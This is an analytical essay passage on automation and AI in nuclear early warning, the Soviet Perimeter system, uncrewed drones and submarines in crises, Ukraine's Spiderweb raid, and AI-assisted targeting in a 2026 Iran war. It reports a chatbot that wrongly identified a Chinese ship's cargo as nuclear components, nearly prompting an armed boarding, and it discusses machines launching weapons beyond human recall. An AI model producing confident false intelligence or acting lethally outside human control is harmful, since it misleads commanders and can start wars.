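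Processing the same sensor's data faster leaves the chance of an attack at 1%. Cutting false alarms tenfold raises it to only 9%, whereas confirmation from an independent system raises it to 99%. Waiting for a report from a different kind of sensor can therefore be worthwhile, even if it takes more time than software could save.

Software also cannot shorten some of that time, because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. Waiting for the northern radars to confirm a satellite warning would take roughly 10 to 15 minutes. A leader may be able to wait that long if the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, but not if it comes from a nearby submarine.

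A shared fault can remove most of this benefit. In the illustration, if just one in every 100 false alarms comes from a shared fault, the chance that an attack is real falls to about even. Connecting more sensors to the same computer, or analysing their data with the same AI model, could therefore make a warning look better confirmed than it is.

A crisis makes any alarm more believable, and to some extent it should. But even if an alarm is 91% likely to be real, about one such alarm in 11 would be false. The calculation also starts from a chance of attack that nobody can measure, so leaders have to estimate it, and their fears can affect the estimate.

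*A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes VRYAN, a computer program that the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed to compare American and Soviet strength and indicate when Soviet leaders needed to strike first. The system was slow, working from accumulated intelligence rather than seconds of sensor data. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched what the leaders already believed, so the program reinforced the leaders' fears. The alarm peaked in 1983, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during Able Archer, a NATO command exercise. VRYAN was dangerous because it could make leaders readier to believe the next alarm, however quickly or slowly it arrived.

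### Can AI give leaders more time?

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in the same work that automation can give leaders more time to decide by speeding up processing and communications. To illustrate with hypothetical times, suppose a submarine's missile will land in 12 minutes. Detecting it takes one minute, assessing the warning takes six, and carrying out a launch order takes three, so the leader has two minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to two minutes, the leader has six. The same saving helps less when the warning is longer. For a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight, it raises the leader's time from 20 minutes to 24.

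AI might also make the assessment more accurate. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other tools could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles or recognise that a sensor was faulty, which might have helped in 1983. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data in one system. But Agahi warns that detecting a launch is easier than working out what it means, which depends on the political and military situation.

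No nuclear power has ever launched a nuclear attack on another, so there are no past examples to train a warning system on. Software can detect unusual activity, but a country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to retaliate.

Automation helped make one safety measure acceptable to the United States and Russia, which stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime after the Cold War. Both could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds, which, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, made their leaders more comfortable with the change. But Russian missiles reportedly returned to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still have hit the United States.

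Leaders may not keep the time that software saves. An opponent can shorten missile flight times by moving submarines closer, and in the illustration, a cut of four minutes cancels the whole gain. Military planners may also use a quicker assessment to recommend an earlier launch, though they have less reason to do so if enough of their weapons would survive an attack.

Procedures can also protect decision time. A rule could require a report from a different kind of sensor before anyone recommends a launch, much as Strategic Air Command's new instructions required a comparison before it alerted its bombers. Clearer wording on alerts could help too. Petrov's screen read "missile strike", although the satellite had only detected a flash. Horowitz and his colleagues suggest that a screen reading "flash" would have reduced the temptation to trust the machine too much, though interpreting it would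 have taken an extra step.

For a state that doubts its forces would survive an attack, faster processing could lead to an earlier launch rather than a longer review. In 2019, the same authors wrote that Chinese officials feared missing a real attack more than they feared a false alarm. China was investing in AI partly to help its troops recognise and respond to a disarming strike sooner.

American priorities have so far moved only slowly in this direction. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in nuclear command brings both opportunities and risks. Their 2026 update, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, found that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear work continued, including on protecting command systems from cyberattacks. This suggests that the promised gain in decision time is still mostly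 a possibility.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a different way to reduce the pressure on its leaders. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was a semi-automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed the leadership. Accounts by former Soviet officers differ in detail, but agree on the basic sequence:

1. In a crisis, the authorities switch the system on.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
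3. If they detect an explosion, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the military's General Staff.
4. If no order to stop arrives within a set time, which accounts put at between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers can then launch rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in their silos.

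Some former officials say the Soviet Union never put the system into service. Several others confirm that it was active but don't make clear how much of it was automatic. In the version described above, a person still makes the final decision, but that person ranks far below the national leadership.

Perimeter was meant to make launch on warning less necessary. A leader who received an uncertain report of incoming missiles could switch it on and wait, confident that the country would retaliate even if the leader died. Perimeter responded to explosions rather than to a satellite's report, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. Perimeter was highly automated but gave people more time, and its own response could take up to an hour.

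According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, former Soviet officers said Perimeter was meant to influence the decisions of Soviet leaders, not American ones. This purpose explains why Moscow kept the system secret, whereas a device such as Schelling's black box can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it.

Keeping Perimeter secret was dangerous because an opponent who did not know about it could attack communications in a limited war without realising that this met one of the conditions for nuclear retaliation. An accident could also produce the wrong combination of signals, for example if a warhead exploded at a Soviet base while communications were down. The officers in the bunker would then have had to decide whether a war had begun, with little information and nobody above them to ask. When Blair learned about the system, he was uneasy that it gave so few people the power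 to launch and relied so heavily on automation.

Whether Perimeter reduced the risk of war depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without it. If they would have launched on an unconfirmed satellite warning, it probably made war less likely. If they would have waited anyway, it mainly added another way for a launch to happen by mistake. The available accounts do not show which they would have done.

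The idea still has supporters, including Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to build its own dead hand (cited in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). Supporters usually argue that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time for a human decision, but this argument is weak for a country whose submarines would survive such an attack.

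### Automated nuclear threats

Perimeter was a defensive system, but a government could use automation to support an aggressive threat. Nuclear threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out against another nuclear power would be suicidal. An automatic launch, like Schelling's black box, takes the choice away from the leader. Political scientists compare this to two drivers racing towards each other in a game of chicken, where one throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the other has to swerve.

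*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments in Britain that tested this idea. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In it, Vladimir Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the orders were real.

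The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and whether Britain should join that attack. In September 2023 they surveyed 800 members of the public, each of whom read one version. In February 2024 they surveyed about 1,060 more, leaving out the statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which made the two versions more alike and the test harder. In October 2024 they showed both versions, in random order, to 117 members of Parliament.

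In the 2023 survey, automating the threat raised respondents' estimate of the chance of Russian nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also made them more willing to back down, with 20% strongly opposing a British attack when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. All three surveys produced some evidence, though somewhat inconsistent, that automated threats were more believable or more effective.

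Despite the threat, between 42% and 47% of participants in the 2023 survey supported an attack on Russian forces. The researchers had also expected automation to increase support for military spending and opposition to nuclear disarmament, but found no significant effect on either. They suggest that any nuclear threat may already have shifted opinion about as far as it could.

The experiment also avoided much of the difficulty, because participants knew that the automatic system was on. In a real crisis, NATO would have to decide whether to believe that it was. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* compares an automatic threat that nobody can demonstrate to tearing out the steering wheel without being able to throw it from the car, so that the driver can no longer swerve but the other driver does not know it.

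A survey also cannot reproduce the pressure on a government that has promised to defend Estonia. The results therefore support the claim that leaders might be tempted to automate a threat more strongly than the claim that the threat would work.

The imagined Russian system would be more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions and then left the launch to a person, whereas this system would launch on a warning, with nobody in Petrov's position to doubt it. A false report of a missile launch could start a nuclear war even if NATO had decided to back down.

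Scharre and Depp see modest progress towards keeping people in control of nuclear launch decisions. They consider China's 2024 agreement with the United States on this principle a valuable first step. The United States, Britain and France have also made some public commitment to human control. Russia has not, which is one reason Schwartz and Horowitz chose it for their scenario.

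## Uncrewed aircraft and submarines in a crisis

Unlike early-warning radars and missile silos, uncrewed aircraft and submarines can move close to an opponent. Most of the uncrewed craft involved in real crises so far have had little autonomy, so these crises help separate the effects of mobility from those of decision speed.

An uncrewed aircraft or submarine can get close to an opponent, leaving little time to judge what it is doing, and its purpose may be unclear. It can reach targets that no fixed weapon threatens, including nuclear forces. If it carries part of a country's own deterrent and is hard to find, it reduces the pressure to strike first. It can also travel beyond the reach of its operators.

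### Two lost machines

On 15 December 2016, about 50 nautical miles (93 kilometres) off the Philippines, the American survey ship USNS Bowditch was about to pick up two ocean gliders, small uncrewed submarines that collect data. A Chinese naval rescue ship lowered a boat and took one of them. The Chinese crew ignored repeated radio calls to return the glider and sailed away, according to the Pentagon's account in Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*.

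The glider was unarmed and had just finished a pre-programmed route, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016). Its purpose was still open to interpretation because it measured salinity, temperature and the speed of sound in water, which navies use to predict how far away sonar can detect a submarine.

China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and wanted to protect passing ships, according to China Daily's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016). Two days after the seizure, China agreed to return the glider, though its spokesman called Washington's publicity "not helpful", The Diplomat's *China Says Will Hand Over Captured US Drone* (2016) reported. A Chinese ship handed the glider to an American destroyer on 19 December.

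At about 4 a.m. on 20 June 2019, an Iranian missile destroyed a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. In statements collected by the United States Institute of Peace, Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while an American general said it was about 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast.

Territorial airspace extends about 22 kilometres from a coast, so by the American account the drone was only 12 kilometres outside it. A Global Hawk cruises at roughly 570 kilometres an hour and could have covered that distance in 76 seconds.

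President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then stopped them about ten minutes before they were due. He said a general had told him that 150 people would die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Washington instead imposed more sanctions and, according to *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), carried out a cyberattack.

Neither incident killed anyone, and leaders had at least a day to consider their response to each. China could also end the dispute by returning the glider, without admitting wrongdoing. Its foreign ministry credited good communication between the two militaries, according to Lincoln Daily News' *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*.

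Iran had no intact aircraft to return, but Trump gave it another way to defuse the crisis by suggesting that someone "loose and stupid" had fired by mistake. He did so even though the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the shooting a clear message. This was easier because the drone had no crew. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference."

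Still, the United States came within minutes of killing people in response to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Trump also had other reasons for restraint, including a campaign promise to get out of "endless wars". The incident shows that the absence of a crew can give a leader a reason to hold back, but it does not show that most leaders would act on that reason.

### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

A closer comparison comes from Turkey, which shot down a Russian drone in October 2015 and a crewed Russian jet the following month. Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone, but after losing the jet it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Even here, the crew was not the only difference. The jet was shot down soon after the drone, which may have added to Moscow's anger.

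The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran the same crisis several times and changed only the aircraft, to isolate the effect of a crew. He randomly assigned the 28 participants, all with military experience, to seven teams. Each team played a US military planning staff and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

The crisis involved two invented countries: Dakastan, an American ally, and its hostile neighbour, Katunia. Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

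| Recommendation | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Operation in Katunia to recover remains or deal with wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be the three with a crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

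The teams' discussions suggest why they differed. One member of a drone team joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crewed aircraft said, "The gloves are off." Anger was only part of the explanation, since teams spent most of their time on practical questions, such as how to prevent another attack. The drone teams worried, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, that doing nothing would make the United States look weak.

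The games could not show whether the presence of a crew mattered in itself or only when the crew died. A separate survey of 158 US military officers tested this by varying whether the pilot of a crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

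These results are good evidence about how American officers react to losing one unarmed aircraft, but weaker evidence about how presidents or other countries would react, or about reactions to a series of losses. No opposing team responded to the players' choices, so the games measured the first response rather than a whole crisis. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that a country with few drones, or one that keeps losing them, might respond more forcefully.

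### Milder incidents, but more of them

The same restraint can encourage attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found evidence that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expect little retaliation. The Global Hawk was the third American drone that Iran or its Houthi allies in Yemen had attacked in two weeks. Iran said it could also have shot down an American P-8 aircraft with 35 people aboard, but chose not to. The claim was self-serving, but it fits the idea that a crew protects an aircraft by making it riskier to attack.

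Governments may also send drones where they would hesitate to send people. Leys imagines an American fighter patrolling disputed islands with four autonomous escorts. One escort classifies a Chinese drone as dangerously close to the fighter and rams it. Nobody dies, so neither government feels forced to retaliate, but each sends more uncrewed patrols. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises "more likely but less dangerous".

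Lin-Greenberg (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about drones generally in *The Remote Revolution*. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says they create "new rungs on the escalation ladder". A leader can send or shoot down a drone as an intermediate step between a protest and an attack on people.

Whether uncrewed patrols make war less likely depends on how many more incidents they cause. Suppose crewed patrols cause two incidents a year, each with a 3% chance of starting a wider conflict. The annual risk is about 6%. If uncrewed patrols cut the chance to 1% per incident but cause ten incidents a year, the annual risk rises to nearly 10%. With four incidents, it would be about 4%.

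These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Lin-Greenberg's experiments support the claim that each incident is less dangerous, but they cannot show how often governments will send drones or shoot them down.

### Threats and tripwires

Low costs affect threats as well as patrols. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, use a standard model in which a country is willing to fight if:

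chance of winning × value of what is in dispute > cost of war

Suppose a strong country has an 80% chance of beating a weak one, and would suffer losses worth 60 in a war with crewed forces. It would fight only over something worth more than 75. If autonomous weapons reduce the losses to 20, it would fight over anything worth more than 25. Threats over issues worth between 25 and 75 would be bluffs with crewed forces, but the country would carry them out with autonomous weapons.

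The weak country therefore has more reason to believe the threats, and may give way without a fight. But the strong country also considers more disputes worth a war. Sterbenz and Trager expect it to make more threats over minor issues and to rely more on its reputation for carrying them out. That could lead to unwanted wars, because a government may fight to avoid looking weak even when it would prefer to compromise.

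Cheap weapons change much less between equally strong countries. Most of the harm these countries risk in war comes from what the opponent can do to their cities and people, and buying drones does not remove that danger. Moving drones to a border is therefore weak evidence that a government would accept such losses. Sterbenz and Trager expect such countries to keep using signals that put people at risk, such as tripwire forces.

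A tripwire force is a small group of soldiers stationed in an allied country. They are too weak to stop an invasion, but their deaths would make it very hard for their government to stay out of the war. Schelling explained what such troops could do: "bluntly, they can die". Leys suggests that if the United States replaced its soldiers near the North Korean border with armed robots, South Korea might doubt that Americans would go to war over destroyed machines. It might then build up its own forces, perhaps including nuclear weapons.

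Lin-Greenberg's results support this concern, since none of the teams that lost a drone recommended a strike. Replacing soldiers with machines would probably weaken a tripwire, but adding machines to help soldiers who stay should not. Adding them might even make the commitment slightly more credible by showing that the ally's defence is a priority.

A government could also program the robots to attack automatically if enough enemy troops crossed the border. As in the uncrewed blockade that Sacks describes, the threat would come from the machines' response rather than from their destruction. But Leys argues that the threat would be convincing only if the robots cut off communication with American commanders once an attack was triggered. A software fault or a large military exercise could then start a war that nobody could call off.

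### A submarine that misses the ceasefire

A machine can also lose contact when nobody wants it to. This is a particular danger underwater, because seawater blocks most radio signals. Leys describes a war between the United States and China in which this prevents a settlement:

1. The United States orders several stealthy autonomous submarines to sink any Chinese naval ship they encounter in the South China Sea.
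2. Each side destroys many of the other's communications satellites and command centres in the Pacific.
3. Two weeks later, the United Nations arranges a ceasefire so that the two countries can negotiate.
4. One of the American submarines, still cut off, sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca.
5. American officials admit that they cannot recall the submarines until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

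None of this requires a fast decision. The submarine could follow the cruiser for six hours before firing, and its commanders still couldn't intervene, because time to review an attack is useful only if an order to stop can reach the weapon.

The loss of contact also makes American promises less believable. A country will not stop fighting unless it expects its opponent to stop too. Even if Washington wants peace, Beijing can see that Washington does not control all of its weapons. Leys compares the submarines to the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting after the Second World War. Those soldiers were too isolated to threaten the peace, but a submarine that can sink a cruiser might threaten it.

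The scenario assumes that several safeguards are missing or fail. Navies can send short messages to submerged submarines from very-low-frequency transmitters on land, which do not need satellites. A submarine could also surface at set times to listen for a public broadcast.

Commanders could also give the order an expiry date. If each submarine could attack for only seven days unless someone renewed its permission, all of them would have stopped hunting before the ceasefire. But an enemy could then stop their attacks by blocking communications for a week. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because these weapons can keep fighting when communications fail, so commanders may resist this safeguard.

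A crewed submarine could also miss news of a ceasefire, but its officers might notice that merchant ships had returned to the area and hold their fire while they tried to find out why. Software would do the same only if its designers had foreseen the situation.

Leys cites Straub, who compares weapons that nobody can recall to Cold War nuclear deterrents. Like Schelling's black box, such weapons might discourage an attack, but they become a serious problem once a war begins.

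### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers

Ukraine has shown that cheap mobile weapons can reach nuclear-capable forces deep inside a large country. On 1 June 2025, its security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases in an operation called Spiderweb. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) describes 18 months of planning, during which Ukraine smuggled drones and explosives into Russia. Trucks then carried 117 small drones, in wooden containers with remote-controlled roofs, to places near the bases. Ukraine targeted five bases, but the attack on one failed because munitions exploded on the way.

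The Security Service of Ukraine claims in *June 1, 2025* that the drones destroyed 41 aircraft. Using videos and satellite images, Janes counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Seven of the destroyed aircraft were Tu-95MS bombers, which can carry nuclear missiles.

Russia had declared 60 to 70 strategic bombers under the New START treaty, about 10% of its deployed strategic missiles and bombers, according to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*. By these figures, Ukraine destroyed roughly a tenth of the bombers but only about 1% of the whole force.

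AI played a limited part in the attack. People chose the targets, and pilots guided the drones over mobile phone networks, possibly from Ukraine. The drones used ArduPilot, free autopilot software popular with hobbyists, which could keep them on course when the signal dropped. The SBU said that some drones lost contact and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when the drones reached their assigned targets.

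Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) adds that developers reportedly trained the AI on old Russian aircraft in museums so that it could find their weak points. It is unclear how many drones finished the attack without a pilot, or how much of that flying needed more than an ordinary autopilot.

In the raid, Ukraine brought the drones close to the bases in trucks, which left the defenders little time to react. Its success did not depend on a fast decision cycle. Ukraine spent a year and a half preparing the raid, and the drones flew slowly for military aircraft.

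Moscow had long maintained that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, but Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that this did not deter Ukraine from attacking. President Vladimir Putin told Trump after the attack that he would "have to respond", according to Axios' *Putin tells Trump he'll hit Ukraine back for surprise drone attack* (2025).

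Russia responded with conventional weapons. On the night of 6 June, it launched 452 missiles and drones at Ukraine, and its defence ministry called the attack retaliation, Euromaidan Press reported in *Trump says Ukraine’s drone strike on Russian military planes justifies bombardment*. The attack killed four people and injured 80, according to a Ukrainian count reported in The Kyiv Independent's *Operation Spiderweb gave Putin a reason to bomb*. Russia had already been bombing Ukrainian cities for more than three years, so it is hard to tell how much of the attack was a response to the raid.

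Lin-Greenberg's findings do not explain this outcome, because they concern countries that lose drones, and Russia lost bombers. A more likely explanation is that the raid left almost all of Russia's nuclear missiles in place, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons for a follow-up attack. In a crisis between Russia and the United States, the loss of seven bombers could look like the start of a much larger attack.

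The lack of a stronger response may also encourage riskier raids. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that Ukraine may conclude it can attack other parts of Russia's nuclear forces, which also include submarines and land-based missiles.

### What faster onboard decisions would change

In the incidents of 2016, 2019 and 2025, people on both sides made the most important decisions. Giving the uncrewed vehicles faster software, and permission to act on its output, would have affected each incident differently.

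The change would be greatest in a case like the Global Hawk's. Suppose the aircraft had been armed, and had detected the Iranian missile and fired back at the battery within seconds. Iranian soldiers might have been dead before Trump heard about the incident. He could still have excused the loss of an uncrewed aircraft, but Iran's leaders would have had to respond to any casualties.

Software may also misclassify signals meant to prevent a fight. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that an AI system patrolling a border could mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. If two such systems faced each other, each could react to the other's fire, and this feedback could lead to a flash war.

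But a fast decision could also prevent an incident. If a drone's software detected that the drone was drifting towards a border, it could turn back before a remote pilot noticed. When there are 76 seconds or less to spare, that could avoid a shootdown. The effect of speed therefore depends largely on whether the machine may only turn back or may also open fire.

Faster decisions would not help the submarine that missed the ceasefire, because its commanders still could not contact it. Deciding faster might make matters worse by leaving less time for a late message to arrive before the submarine launched its torpedo.

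The main benefit of autonomy in a raid like Ukraine's would be independence rather than speed. Drones that could find their own targets would not each need a pilot, or mobile networks that a defender can jam or switch off, so an attacker could send many more of them. A raid large enough to hit submarines in port and missile launchers as well as bombers could threaten a country's ability to retaliate. Its leaders might then feel they had minutes to decide how to respond, rather than the five days Russia took.

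## AI in the 2026 Iran war: rapid targeting and a false report

Ukraine spent a year and a half preparing its attack on Russia's bombers. When the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, it struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, with AI software helping to choose them. One strike that day hit a primary school. That spring, during the war, a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led American forces to board it. People made the formal decisions in both cases, but the targeting software and the chatbot worked at very different speeds.

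### How Maven turns data into targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The software company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, which covers most of the process from intelligence to attack. Two accounts explain how it works: Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel discussion that included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the project. The sequence is roughly this:

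1. Maven collects data from about 170 sources, including radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications.
2. Image-recognition software detects objects, classifies them and tracks them.
3. Maven combines the results into a single picture of the battlefield.
4. Officers request a list of targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by importance.
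5. Maven suggests which unit should attack each target, from what direction and with which weapon.
6. A commander decides whether to strike.
7. After the strike, Maven processes the damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes.

Anthropic's language model Claude had helped with the target lists since late 2024. Klare reports that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies instead.

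Maven combines AI with ordinary software for matching and combining data, and Shanahan said it was fair to ask how much of it is AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems and can now go from finding a target to attacking it in a single system. Some of the time saved therefore probably comes from no longer moving information between programs by hand.

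The time a person has to review a target depends on whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic. In deliberate targeting, staff nominate and check a target in advance, which suits bridges and buildings. In dynamic targeting, they respond to something that has just appeared, such as a person leaving a bunker. Shanahan said that a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, still decides whether to strike a dynamic target, but that the whole process can take less than ten minutes.

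### A thousand targets in a day

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, cites a Bloomberg report that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* instead gives roughly 1,000 as the number of targets that Maven and Claude suggested. If both are right, commanders accepted almost every suggestion, but journalists may have described the same number in two ways.

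The White House says the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. They included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* cites reports that American forces hit more targets in the first four days than in six months against the Islamic State group, which works out to at least 45 times as many per day.

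These numbers measure operational tempo, not how quickly anyone made a decision. A high tempo can leave time for careful review if enough people share the work. Reviewing 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 125 people one eight-hour shift, while reviewing them for ten minutes each would take 21 people.

Those people may be hard to find. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely fill targeting jobs. The Wall Street Journal, also cited by The Decoder, warned that the military had underfunded its review of lethal decisions.

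Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that humans make the final decision to strike and that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Neither statement indicates how long anyone spent on a target. Steven Feldstein, another member of the Council on Foreign Relations panel, asked whether 70 seconds or a couple of minutes would be enough for a meaningful review.

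### The school in Minab

On 28 February, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Klare puts the death toll at more than 170 and Keating at more than 150. Most of the dead were children.

The school had once been part of a military base, and the official American target database still listed it as a naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to the Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises, the tool was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old.

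The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on entries that people type in. Its automated replacement is years late.

American rules require commanders to distinguish military from civilian objects, and Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign. An optional further check, called target vetting, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It remains unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

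Investigators mainly blamed the data. They found two central failures, the missed note and the unconnected systems. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". The Pentagon had a reason to defend software it was rapidly adopting, but a record that had been wrong for years supports its explanation. Klare nevertheless reports that the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised, and considers AI's role in the strike unclear.

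A recent image or a local map would have been more useful than extra time. Slowing the campaign might not have saved the school, because a reviewer who spent an hour instead of a minute on an old image might still have approved the strike. The school was a fixed target, and planners had already had years to notice that the building had changed.

Speed could still have made the harm worse in two ways. A longer target list produces more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If one record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date and reviewers catch none of them, a campaign against 13,000 targets will include 13 such mistakes. A fast campaign also leaves less time to learn from the first mistake. If it takes a week to discover that a database is unreliable, forces striking at 45 times the daily rate will have relied on it for 45 times as many strikes by then.

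More automation might have prevented this mistake. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a person. Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Keating.

### Did rapid targeting widen the war?

The war spread as Iran attacked Gulf states as well as Israel, hitting hotels, American radars and communications, an Amazon data centre, and oil and gas facilities. Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA official on the Council on Foreign Relations panel, said damage in Qatar could reduce the country's production of liquefied natural gas for years. She called Iran's approach horizontal escalation, meaning it extended the fighting to more places instead of using more powerful weapons.

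There is little evidence that the speed of American targeting caused this. Shanahan said that Iran decided at the beginning of the war not to fight the American air force and navy directly, because it knew it would lose. It relied instead on large numbers of cheap drones, most of them pre-programmed and, as far as Shanahan could tell, without AI. A slower American campaign with the same advantage in aircraft and missiles would have given Iran much the same reason to look for easier targets. Political leaders had also decided to start a large war before the rapid targeting began.

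The extremely high tempo of the strikes did not stop leaders from pausing the war. A two-week ceasefire began in early April, and more than three months into the war, the panel's moderator, Missy Ryan, described something resembling a ceasefire, though the parties kept testing it. Rapid strikes on more than 2,000 command-and-control targets could have made escalation harder to control by leaving Iran's leaders unable to restrain their own forces.

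Other countries may react later. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that militaries able to find more targets will want more missiles to hit them. It notes that the US Navy asked for a 1,200% increase in Tomahawk production after the war, but acknowledges there is no evidence that targeting software caused the request. A long campaign uses up missiles with or without such software.

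The institute also warns that countries with small nuclear arsenals may build more weapons if they fear that such software could find their mobile launchers. The war with Iran could not test this because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

The campaign's first months provide better evidence that rapid targeting can multiply errors than that it can widen a war. A much slower process led to the incident that was more dangerous for relations between nuclear powers.

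### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) cited four anonymous sources in reporting that the intelligence report was false and that AI had helped to produce it.

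The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence.

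Commanders believed the false report and planned to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that a chatbot had helped to write it, found the mistake and called off the interception. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The article adds that CNN's sources knew of similar earlier errors.

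CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Keating notes that the account also doesn't explain how officials discovered the error. It would be more reassuring if a routine check had caught it than if one person had happened to be suspicious.

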